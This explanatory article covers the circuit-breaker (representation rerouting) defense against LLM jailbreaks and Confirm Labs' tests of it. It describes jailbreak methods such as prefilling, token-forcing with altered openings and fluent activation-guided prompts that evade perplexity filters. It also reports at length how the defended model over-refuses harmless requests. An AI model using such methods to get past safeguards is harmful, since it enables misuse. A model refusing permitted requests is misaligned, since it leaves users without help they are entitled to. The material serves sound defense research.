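# Confirm Labs' "Breaking Circuit Breakers" and the robustness claims it tested

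## What are circuit breakers, and what was claimed for them?

In July 2024 T. Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar of the research group Confirm Labs published "Breaking Circuit Breakers", a short test of a new defense against the misuse of language models. The defense, circuit breakers, trains a model so that starting to produce harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it that June in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, and Gray Swan AI, the company where Andy Zou did the work, released code and models in July. A few days later, on July 15, a summary of Confirm Labs' results, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* by mikes (2024), appeared on the forum LessWrong with a link to the full write-up on the group's site. It reported that the protected model refused far more harmless requests than the original, was moderately vulnerable to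 a variation on a standard automated attack, and was highly vulnerable to a newer attack guided by the model's internal activations.

Thompson and Sklar came to the subject from statistics and scientific computing. Thompson built earthquake simulations during doctoral work at Harvard, according to the Institute for Progress' page *T. Ben Thompson*. Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, derived error guarantees for simulated clinical trials. By January 2024 Thompson and Sklar had moved on to the internals of language models. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) adapted a known attack algorithm to find readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model, and said the result would probably be useful for attacks too. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, Thompson,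 writing as tbenthompson, called the circuit-breakers paper "actually a major step forward in adversarial defense".

### Jailbreaks and the older defenses

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it processes the text so far through a series of layers. Each layer computes long vectors of numbers, called internal activations or representations.

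Developers use refusal training to make models decline harmful requests, fine-tuning them on human judgments of safe and unsafe responses. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack.

Refusal training can be easy to bypass. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fulfilled 12.4% of harmful requests when Zou and colleagues asked directly. It fulfilled 84.9% when the attacker supplied the first words of its answer, a technique called prefilling. Zou and colleagues attribute this to refusal training supervising only the model's output. In their account, the model learns to enter a refusing state, but the states that generate harmful text remain, and an attack that gets past the refusal can reach them.

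One remedy is adversarial training, which means generating attacks during training and teaching the model to refuse them. This takes a lot of compute and tends to protect only against attacks similar to those in the training data. For comparison, Zou and colleagues used R2D2, a Mistral-7B model adversarially trained against GCG, an automated search for text strings that defeat a model's refusals. GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 7.8% of the time, but TAP-T, a black-box attack (one that sees only a model's inputs and outputs), succeeded 68.7% of the time.

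### How representation rerouting works

Circuit breakers are a family of defenses that act on a model's activations instead of text. Zou and colleagues released a training method called representation rerouting (RR), which Confirm Labs tested. RR needs two datasets and two copies of the model.

The first dataset, the circuit breaker set, contains short harmful requests and matching answers. Zou and colleagues prompted an uncensored model to write them, then removed any that were too similar to the test questions. The second, the retain set, contains ordinary instructional conversations and questions designed to expose exaggerated refusal, on which the model should behave as before. For Llama-3, they added examples of proper refusals. When a model trained to refuse turns down a harmful request, it never enters the state that RR is supposed to disrupt. They therefore deleted the request from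 some harmful examples and kept the answer, so that the model would read harmful text without refusing first.

One copy of the model stays frozen as a reference. The other has LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices attached to the existing weights. At each training step, both copies process the same text, and the training procedure compares their activations at layers 10 and 20.

On harmful text, the procedure computes the rerouting loss:

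rerouting loss = ReLU(cosine similarity of original and new activations)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training lowers the loss by turning the new activation away from the old one until the two are at right angles. The loss is then zero, so it doesn't turn the activation any further.

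The retain loss is the straight-line (L2) distance between the original model's activations and the trained copy's on text from the retain set. Lowering it keeps the copy's activations close to the original's on that text.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the frozen model's activation is (3, 4) and the trained copy's is (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 15, so their cosine is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6.

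| New activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.47 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The same change that earns a perfect score on harmful text is therefore penalized on harmless text, so the model has to learn to tell the two apart. The rerouting loss ignores length, so (6, 8) still scores 1 against (3, 4) because it points the same way. The loss also accepts any direction at right angles to the original, whether the resulting text is a refusal or gibberish. Zou and colleagues tried pushing activations toward a random direction, as an earlier method for removing knowledge from models had done, but some versions failed to converge and the cosine loss was more stable.

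The total loss at step *t* of *T* is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that change as training goes on:

total loss = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × rerouting loss + α(*t*/2*T*) × retain loss

For Llama-3, the constant α was 10. The weights on the rerouting and retain losses start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and end at 5 each. The early steps therefore mainly disrupt harmful representations, and later steps give more weight to preserving the others. Training took 150 steps, about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

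Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to both the user's and the assistant's words in the circuit breaker set. So although they describe the method as interrupting a harmful answer, training also disturbs the model's activations while it is still reading a request.

To check the mechanism, they gave the trained Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with those of the original model. The activations diverged sharply at layers 10 and 20 while the model was still processing the opening, but not at layer 5, which is below the layers that the loss targets. In another example, on Mistral, the activations diverged only after generation had started.

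### What the paper measured

The main tests used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. A judge model classified whether each response fulfilled the request, and Zou and colleagues checked its classifications by hand. They tested hand-written jailbreaks, three automated methods for producing jailbreak prompts (AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR), translation into six languages, and prefilling. They also tested white-box attacks, which use access to the model's weights and activations. GCG searches for prompt text, the input-embedding attack optimizes the vectors that enter the model in place of words, and the RepE attack alters activations directly.

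They tested RR versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, as well as Cygnet, Gray Swan's version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods for controlling activations. The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B + RR | Cygnet | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B + RR | R2D2 (adversarial training) |
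|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Hand-written | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Translation | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
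| Input embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
| RepE | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
| **Average** | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |
| **MT-Bench** | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |

RR cut average attack success by 90% on Llama-3 and 87% on Mistral. The averages include the row with no attack, but leaving it out changes little (for Llama-3, average success then falls from 40.9% to 4.1%). R2D2 did better than RR against GCG, which it was trained against, and against translation. RR did better in every other row, usually by a wide margin.

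Cygnet's average comes entirely from the input-embedding attack, which Zou and colleagues consider unrealistically strong. They describe Cygnet's improvement as roughly two orders of magnitude, but the average fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48.

RR also reduced harmful outputs in two other settings. It cut the compliance rate of a model that accepts images from 91.0% to 14.3% when the attacker used images optimized to draw out harmful answers. It cut harmful calls by a Llama-3 agent that calls software functions from 82% to 14% when the attacker forced the answer to begin with a function call. The agent's score on a benchmark of ordinary function calling rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

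### What the paper claimed

Zou and colleagues also make broader claims than the table's results. They call the method "attack-agnostic" because the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". On this view, a defender doesn't need to anticipate the attacker's wording, because every successful attack must end in the same kind of internal state, which RR has made unusable. They present this as a move away from the cat-and-mouse pattern in which each defense lasts only until the next attack.

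The premise is plausible, and the low success rates across many different attacks support it, but it is empirical. RR trains on activations from a particular body of harmful text, at two layers, and the argument works only if a new attack cannot produce a harmful answer through activations that the training did not change. The attacks in the table were "unseen" in the sense that RR did not train on them, although Zou and colleagues did choose the training settings by looking at fixed attack examples from HarmBench's validation set. The attacks in the table were also all existing attacks or standard recipes, and none was adaptive, meaning designed around how RR works.

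The method's success also depends much more on the subject of the request than on the form of the attack. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Zou and colleagues reported results for models whose circuit breaker set covered a single category of harm. A model trained on cybercrime alone had an attack success rate of 4.4% on cybercrime requests and 80.1% on misinformation requests. Broader categories carried over better. Training on the one labeled "harmful" gave rates of 1.9% on its own category and 20.6% on chemical and biological requests. Zou and colleagues accept that the defender must cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, which is probably easier than listing every possible attack but can still leave gaps.

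Zou and colleagues also claimed that robustness came with almost no loss of capability. They put the drop at less than 1%, which matches the MT-Bench scores and the average over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3, unchanged at 65.4 for Mistral). Individual benchmarks moved more; on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, Llama-3 lost 1.8 points and Mistral 2.2. A bigger limitation is that such benchmarks contain few innocent questions that sound dangerous, so a model can keep its scores and still turn away people who ask them. Zou and colleagues checked for this separately in an appendix and found some increase in refusals. It was also the first thing Confirm Labs tested.

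Zou and colleagues limit their claims more than the headlines might suggest. They say the method addresses only one attacker goal, which is to get a model to produce content it should never produce for anyone. It does not defend against attacks that make an image classifier choose the wrong label, since no label is harmful in itself. They also note that their prefilling attack used generic openings and that more specific ones can be more effective. They claim dramatically better robustness only for single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply.

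## Did the defense make the model refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal means refusing a request the model could have answered safely. Thompson and Sklar tested for it on part of OR-Bench-80k, a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. The original Llama-3-8B refused 4% of the prompts tested, and the RR version refused 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had tested for it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and found a much smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Both results can be right, because the two collections contain very different requests.

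### How the two test sets differ

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) collects prompts that a model should answer but is likely to refuse. Such prompts are rare in everyday use, so Cui and colleagues made them from harmful ones. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and hate. Mixtral then rewrote each request into five harmless prompts that a model might still refuse. For example, a question about killing someone could become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Mixtral's early attempts relied on fictional settings and reassuring words such as "legal" and "safe", so Cui and colleagues told it to avoid both.

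Some rewrites were still harmful, so three other models voted on each prompt, and the prompts that a majority judged safe went into the collection. A rejected prompt was reconsidered if Mistral-7B's answer to it was safe. Compared with expert labels, the vote accepted 16% of harmful prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, which Cui and colleagues consider an overestimate, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful. Even a share several times larger couldn't explain a refusal rate of 38.5%.

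Zou and colleagues took 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, so their percentages for Llama-3 correspond to 11 refusals before RR and 31 after. If the two counts came from independent samples, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 tries. On Mistral-7B, refusals rose from 10 to 17, which could more easily be chance. Zou and colleagues counted refusals by searching answers for typical refusal phrases, but for the RR models they also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, to catch garbled answers. This makes sense for a defense that can turn an answer into gibberish, but it means that an RR model's answer could be counted as a refusal in a way that an original model's answer could not.

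Zou and colleagues acknowledged the increase but argued that it was modest, since Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests. A commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that OR-Bench gave a different ranking and asked why. Thompson then tested five models on 200 random WildChat prompts and the same OR-Bench subset as before. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused.

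| | WildChat, 500 prompts (Zou and colleagues) | WildChat, 200 prompts (Thompson) | OR-Bench subset (Thompson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B + RR | 6.2 | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 2.5 | 1.5 |

RR refused less than half as often as Claude 3 Opus on WildChat, but more than four times as often on OR-Bench. Its OR-Bench rate was far higher than those of the other four models, but not unusually high compared with older commercial models. On the full OR-Bench collection, Cui and colleagues measured refusal rates of 49% for an early GPT-3.5 Turbo and 73% for Claude 2.1.

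Thompson's WildChat sample is too small to establish by itself that refusals rose. The figures correspond to 11 refusals for Llama-3 and 18 for RR. If each model had been given a separate sample of prompts, chance would produce a gap of seven or more about 18% of the time. But both were given the same prompts, so the odds depend on how many responses changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals. If RR refused everything Llama-3 refused plus seven more prompts, the odds of a change that one-sided are 1 in 64, the same as seven coin tosses all landing the same way. If RR newly refused nine prompts and newly answered two, the odds are about 1 in 15.

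The OR-Bench gap is harder to attribute to chance. Thompson's comments don't include the size of the subset, but even with only 50 prompts, the percentages would mean about 2 refusals against 19. Chance would produce a gap that large far less than once in a thousand tries.

Thompson also read every WildChat prompt that at least one of the five models had refused. Many of the refusals had nothing to do with danger. For example, Claude declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, while GPT-4o wrote it. Some answers counted as refusals because the model had asked for clarification. GPT-4o, which labeled the answers, also marked a "decent number" as refusals by mistake. Thompson wasn't sure whether these errors widened or narrowed the gaps between models. Zou and colleagues' comparison with Claude is weaker because much of Claude's 20% refusal rate reflects a policy on copyright.

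Some refusals did look like the OR-Bench ones. When asked for two websites with free ebooks, Llama-3 suggested Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, while RR refused. Thompson concluded that RR had the same problem on both collections and that OR-Bench contained more of the prompts that expose it. That seems the best reading of the numbers. The training data may also be part of the reason RR refused more often on OR-Bench. The ordinary conversations in RR's retain set resemble WildChat more than OR-Bench. The set's suspicious-sounding questions came from XSTest, a collection of 250 handwritten prompts, and evidently didn't prevent the refusals on OR-Bench.

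The commenter who had asked about the ranking also wondered whether WildChat might be the more important test. It probably is for a company estimating how many of its users will run into needless refusals, which rose on WildChat by about four per hundred requests. But it is a poor test of whether a defense can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because so few of its prompts are hard to classify. Ordinary prompts can also miss over-refusal in other defenses. Two defenses covered in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, math and coding questions, yet raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. OR-Bench shouldn't be the only test either, since two open-weight GPT models in *aiXamine* (2026) scored badly on it but well on other over-refusal tests.

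### Is it a problem if the model refuses suspicious requests?

Another commenter doubted that these refusals were a flaw, and thought it fine for a model to refuse a request as oddly worded as one for help installing Python "without unauthorized access". A developer could reasonably take that view of this prompt. Refusing is harder to defend when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to watch out for, which is the kind of borderline question that Cui and colleagues think a model should answer.

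Thompson replied by distinguishing where the developer draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests from how hard it is for an attacker to get a model across that line. The two are separate in principle, but the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to move the line or, in Thompson's words, "just make the model more jumpy and afraid of responding". RR's gains against attacks therefore look smaller after accounting for the extra refusals.

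Suppose a model scores each request from 1 to 10 for how harmful it seems and refuses those above a threshold. It receives 100 harmful requests that an attacker has disguised and 100 harmless ones that sound suspicious.

| Alarm score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | 35 |
| 3–4 | 10 | 30 |
| 5–6 | 20 | 20 |
| 7–8 | 30 | 10 |
| 9–10 | 35 | 5 |

If the model refuses requests that score 7 or above, it refuses 65 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, and the attack success rate is 35%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 5, the model refuses 85 harmful requests and the attack success rate falls to 15%, which would look like a large gain in robustness. But the model now also refuses 35 harmless requests, and it is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, because the scores haven't changed.

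One way to check for this is Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. In the example, J is 50 points at both thresholds. A defense that refused 85% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones would score 70. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, use J to compare models on biology questions because they found that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly. On its leaderboard, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but they refuse between 3% and 91% of harmless ones.

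A rough J for RR depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Averaged over the tests in Zou and colleagues' main table, the original Llama-3 withheld harmful content 61.9% of the time and RR 96.2%. Subtracting the OR-Bench refusal rates gives a J of 57.9 for the original and 57.7 for RR, so RR shows no improvement. Subtracting the WildChat rates instead gives 59.7 and 90.0, a gain of about 30 points. The OR-Bench comparison is harsh on RR because Cui and colleagues designed those prompts to be mistaken for harmful ones. Still, it supports Thompson's point that the attack results can't be judged without the refusal rates on harmless prompts.

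A lower threshold for refusing is unlikely to explain everything, though, because RR also blocked nearly all prefilling attacks, which start the model's response past the point where it would normally refuse.

Zou and colleagues also made one comparison between RR and another defense at the same refusal rate. They trained harmfulness probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and stop the answer when they detect harmful content. They set the probes' thresholds so that Llama-3 would refuse 6.2% of WildChat requests, the same as with RR. Averaged over direct requests and four kinds of attack, harmful requests succeeded 9.0% of the time with a simple linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network and 3.1% with RR. This is the right kind of comparison, but two defenses with the same refusal rate on WildChat could still differ widely on OR-Bench.

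### Words or meaning?

Thompson suspected that RR had made the model react to individual words instead of judging the whole request. Adding phrases like "without breaking the law" to harmless prompts produced many mistaken refusals, including one to a person with Covid who was struggling to breathe and wanted help getting treatment. The RR model also refused to respond to a remark that asked for nothing and only mentioned a neighbor who dealt drugs and liked guns, while the original Llama-3 offered sympathy.

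The commenter who had raised the WildChat question replied that this explanation was far from complete. RR also refused a euphemistic question about killing one's boss and harmful requests translated into French, all of which a simple word filter would have missed.

Later work on the models' activations suggests how both observations could be true. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The classifiers did this well, but they labeled most OR-Bench prompts as harmful. In these models, a harmless question about a dangerous subject produces activations much like those of a harmful request on the same subject, so RR would probably disrupt both. If RR does respond to the subject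 of a request, it could catch a euphemism or a translation, but it would also make the model refuse the remark about the neighbor. The study used only 100 prompts of each kind, and its models had not been trained with RR.

### Later measurements

Two research groups have since trained their own circuit-breaker models and compared them with the original models. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added harmful answers from multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over several messages, to the original harmful training data. Zhang and colleagues used different training data and tested on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, about 1,000 OR-Bench prompts chosen because several leading models had refused them. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused before and after circuit-breaker training.

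| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, original data | 8.0 → 14.3 | 4.3 → 18.0 | 1.7 → 6.7 |
| Lu and colleagues, multi-turn data added | 8.0 → 36.0 | 4.3 → 55.0 | 1.7 → 34.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hard subset | 65.2 → 74.2 | 14.5 → 52.4 | 18.8 → 19.0 |

These results support Confirm Labs' finding that the defense made the model refuse more harmless requests, but the increase was smaller. With the original data, refusals on Llama-3 rose by about 6 percentage points, compared with 34.5 in Thompson's test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues trained for longer and on more layers than Zou and colleagues did, and tested on different prompts. Refusals also rose in their other tests. On PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, refusals on Llama-3 rose from 13.7% to 26.0% with the original data.

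Zhang and colleagues' results are also consistent with a trade-off. On Mistral, circuit breakers cut average attack success from 46.1% to 9.3%, and refusals more than tripled. On Qwen, attack success fell only from 18.1% to 16.9%, and refusals rose only slightly. Cui and colleagues had found a similar pattern across 32 ordinary models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

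In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B had an over-refusal rate of 16.5%, the lowest of the five defenses compared. The other four ranged from 20.0% to 39.5%. The comparison leaves out the undefended model, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals circuit breakers added.

Lu and colleagues reduced the trade-off by adding up to 500 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, with helpful answers, to the retain set of their multi-turn version. Llama-3's refusals on OR-Bench fell from 36.0% to 11.7%, and the model resisted the multi-turn attacks as well as before. However, the added prompts came from OR-Bench, so the test closely resembled the training data. On the handwritten prompts of XSTest, refusals fell less, from 23.6% to 14.0%, and remained above the original Llama-3's 6.8%.

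## What did the two attacks show?

Confirm Labs' other two findings concerned attacks on the RR model. In the LessWrong summary, mikes called the model's vulnerability "moderate" for the variation on a standard attack and "high" for the one guided by activations. These ratings are Confirm Labs' own judgments of how easily each attack worked, not levels on a standard scale.

### A different opening

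Token-forcing is an automated search for a prompt that makes a model likely to begin its answer with chosen words. Attackers usually choose the start of a compliant answer, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. But a harmful answer can begin in many ways, and any of them would work for the attacker. If every attack in a test aims at similar openings, a defense could score well by blocking only those. Confirm Labs therefore aimed the same kind of search at a different opening, and the attack got past the defense.

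The summary gave a broader reason for the test, but overstated it by saying that all the attacks in the circuit-breakers paper relied on token-forcing. Of the nine attacks that Zou and colleagues ran on text models, three do: GCG, the input-embedding attack and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts and scores them by how likely they make the opening. Prefilling is closely related, but the attacker writes the opening directly instead of searching. The other five, which don't try to maximize the likelihood of an opening, are hand-written jailbreaks, translation, two methods in which a language model writes the prompts (TAP-T and PAIR), and the RepE attack on activations.

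If RR had learned to resist only one aim, it should have done much worse against those five. The table groups the paper's results to check this, giving average attack success rates in percent.

| | Llama-3-8B | With RR | Reduction | Mistral-7B | With RR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three token-forcing attacks | 42.9 | 4.0 | 91% | 91.4 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 96% | 95.0 | 4.9 | 95% |
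| Five other attacks | 31.0 | 4.4 | 86% | 68.1 | 12.2 | 82% |

RR did slightly worse against the other five, but it still blocked most of what had worked on the original models. A narrower version of Confirm Labs' worry remains. Every attack that used the model's own probabilities or gradients to search for an input sought the same kind of opening. Such searches are the most likely to find a weakness no person would guess, and the paper included none with a different aim.

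The commenter who had asked about WildChat was surprised that changing the opening made such a difference. Thompson, writing as tbenthompson, replied that Confirm Labs had often seen this in well-defended models. Llama 2 and Phi-3 were the hardest open models it had attacked, but changing the opening made both easy to break. Thompson took this as evidence that defenses generalize poorly beyond their training examples.

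Alternatively, some openings may be better targets on any model, defended or not. An opening that the model is already fairly likely to produce for a given request should take less searching to force. Testing the same openings on the original Llama-3 and the RR version, over many requests, would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the result counts against the claim that RR works whatever the attack, since a small change to a familiar attack got past it.

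### One request, four tries

A second commenter thought the experiment showed too little to justify the phrase "moderate vulnerability", because Confirm Labs had tuned the opening on a single request and then tested it on that same request. Thompson didn't dispute this description of the test, but said the phrase reflected how easy it had been to find an opening that worked, which took four tries.

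Four tries give only a rough estimate of how often a new opening would succeed. If each opening had the same independent chance of success, a first success on the fourth try would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 71% for that chance. Thompson also chose the openings by judgment, so the range applies only to one person's guesses about one request. The test does show that a researcher could break the model on at least one harmful request without much trouble.

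In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Confirm Labs complained that other researchers' papers often make an attack look too good by choosing a model and task that are very easy to attack, or by running the rival method with poor settings. One paper left the well-defended Llama-2-chat out of its main comparison and reported in an appendix that its method struggled on that model. The test of RR is open to a similar doubt because it used a single request, which may have been easy.

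The critic also thought the weakness would be easy to repair. The attack needs a person or a second model to write a plausible opening for the request, and a developer could produce such openings too and train the model to resist them. Thompson wasn't convinced, because there are a great many possible openings and Thompson hadn't seen any model come close to resisting them all.

The critic then narrowed the claim, saying that training on varied openings was a natural and easy patch to try, but that they didn't know how well it would generalize. By then the two mostly agreed on the facts, and both wanted to see the experiment.

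Even a successful patch would make RR less appealing. A developer who has to keep generating new openings to train against is doing adversarial training, which Zou and colleagues had hoped to replace.

### The activation-guided attack

The second attack used a new method that Confirm Labs described in a separate paper later that month. The method counts as white-box because it uses the model's activations to search for the words of a prompt, but the finished attack is just a prompt. The commenter who had asked about WildChat had assumed that the attack also altered the model's activations. After Thompson explained that it didn't, the commenter called it "a great attack".

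Confirm Labs reported that the method broke the RR model easily, even when the search also had to produce fluent text. Fluency matters because many automated attacks produce near-gibberish, which a developer can filter out. Thompson described one such filter in a comment on Confirm Labs' earlier work. If 99.99% of users' messages fall below a certain level of improbability, the developer can reject everything above it and turn away only about 100 of every million ordinary messages. Thompson expected that useful text attacks would soon need some fluency to get past these filters. Zou and colleagues wrote that such filters stop only attackers who don't plan for them.

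The finding also casts doubt on the paper's tests of very powerful attackers. Zou and colleagues described their attacks on embeddings and activations as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities", and both succeeded less than 10% of the time on Llama-3 with RR. But each token of a prompt enters the model as a vector, so an attacker who can choose the input vectors directly can reproduce any prompt. The best embedding attack must therefore be at least as strong as the best prompt of the same length.

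If an ordinary prompt breaks the model easily, an embedding attack that nearly always fails has probably missed inputs that would have worked. This isn't certain, because Confirm Labs' prompts may have been longer or its requests easier. Still, there is reason to suspect that the reported success rate was well below the true worst case. Other researchers soon re-ran the embedding attack.

The RepE attack has a similar limitation. It requires more access to the model than chatbot users have, but it applies directions computed in advance from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts instead of searching for the change that would work best on a particular request. An attacker with less access but a better search method can therefore do more damage.

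### Why test with access that attackers lack?

Most people who try to jailbreak a commercial model can't see its weights or activations. The same commenter pointed out that people who have the weights don't need a clever prompt, because they can fine-tune the model until it complies. Thompson agreed that fine-tuning is enough for anyone who only wants harmful text from an open model, and expected that to hold unless someone finds a reliable way to remove the underlying knowledge.

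For this reason, Thompson sees research on attacks and defenses as mostly about closed models. Users of these models have to rely on black-box attacks, but the developers have the weights and can use white-box attacks to look for weaknesses before others find them. They can then train a better defense on the prompts they discover, and the search may show which parts of the model are vulnerable.

Thompson also hoped that prompts found by attacks guided by a model's middle layers might work on other models. Researchers often say that these layers represent concepts, while the early and late layers deal more with wording, so such prompts might depend more on meaning.

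Thompson offered this only as a possibility, but some attacks do transfer between models. Andy Zou and others showed in 2023 that text found by a gradient search on open models could also work on closed ones, so an attacker can sometimes run the search on one model and use the result on another. If an attack doesn't transfer, its success in a white-box setting shows that a dangerous prompt exists, but not that an ordinary user could find it. A developer would still want to know, since a user might reach the same weakness by trial and error.

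### One failure or a higher cost?

The argument over the single request came partly from different ideas of what a robustness test should measure. Another commenter defended Confirm Labs, saying that a defense should be judged by its worst case rather than its average, so a single case study can be informative. One successful prompt is enough to refute a claim that RR works against every attack.

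Zou and colleagues' results already showed that some prompts got through, so one more success can't refute their average. The new information was how little Thompson had to change to get that success.

The critic accepted that worst cases matter "in some sense", but wanted to know how much harder RR had made attacks. If GCG needed four times as many runs per success, even with an opening chosen by hand for each request, the critic would consider that a very strong result for circuit breakers.

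Whether a factor of four is a lot depends on the attacker. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of breaking the original model and a 10% chance of breaking the RR version.

| | Original | With RR |
|---|---|---|
| Average runs per success | 2.5 | 10 |
| Runs for at least a 90% chance of one success | 5 | 22 |
| Average runs for 300 successes | 750 | 3,000 |

At ten minutes a run, someone who wants a single answer and can work in private would need less than four hours for 22 runs, which is hardly a deterrent. A project that needs 300 separate answers would take much longer, unless one prompt works for many requests. If the attacker has to use a closed service, the extra runs also give the developer more chances to notice.

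Neither side had measured the real factor for RR. *Scaling Trends* (2024) shows how this could be done, by comparing how much computing power attackers and defenders use. On a spam-detection task, each time the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate. Larger models gained more from the training, so the balance could eventually shift toward the defender. A comparable curve for RR would be more useful to a developer than the word "moderate".

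The critic also warned that apparent jailbreaks are often false. A model may seem to comply but fail on a request that requires detailed technical knowledge. The risk is especially high when researchers use token-forcing to test RR. Token-forcing targets only the opening of the answer, while RR is supposed to disrupt the answer after it starts, so nonsense could follow a compliant first line. A fair test has to judge the whole answer, as Zou and colleagues did.

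Tests can also overestimate robustness, since a low success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) collected 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken models, and concluded that current automated attacks give limited assurance about robustness in real use.

Thompson viewed circuit breakers more favorably than the title "Breaking Circuit Breakers" suggests. Thompson called the circuit breakers paper "a major step forward" and thought the method was "generalizing better than most defense I've seen before". The attack findings conflict with the paper's suggestion that RR had moved beyond the cat-and-mouse pattern of attack and defense. They are still consistent with Thompson's praise, because a defense can be better than its predecessors and have weaknesses that a researcher finds within days.

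## How did the defense's authors respond, and what did other tests find?

In June 2024, soon after the circuit breakers paper appeared and before outsiders had a model to test, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger published a list of concerns on LessWrong and attached probabilities to several of them.

Roger suspected that some part of a model trained with RR classifies text as harmful, and that the model then scrambles its own activations. If so, a developer could get the same protection without retraining the model, by training a harmfulness probe on the activations and stopping the answer whenever the probe flags the text. Roger also thought that standard searches might look weak against RR because the scrambling disrupts them, and that an attacker who targeted the part that classifies the text might do much better.

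| Prediction | Roger's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A good probe trained on the same data will match or beat circuit breakers | 70% | False, by Roger's own ruling |
| If Gray Swan releases Cygnet's weights, someone will find good text-only jailbreaks within three months | 80% | Weights still closed in August 2024 |
| Someone will find them for Cygnet through a public API within three months | 50% | Apparently true |
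| After a year, no lab will use anything closer to circuit breakers than to probes or adversarial training | 70% | Unclear |

The two jailbreak predictions cover only Cygnet because, as Roger later noted, the paper's own results showed that RR alone wasn't perfectly robust.

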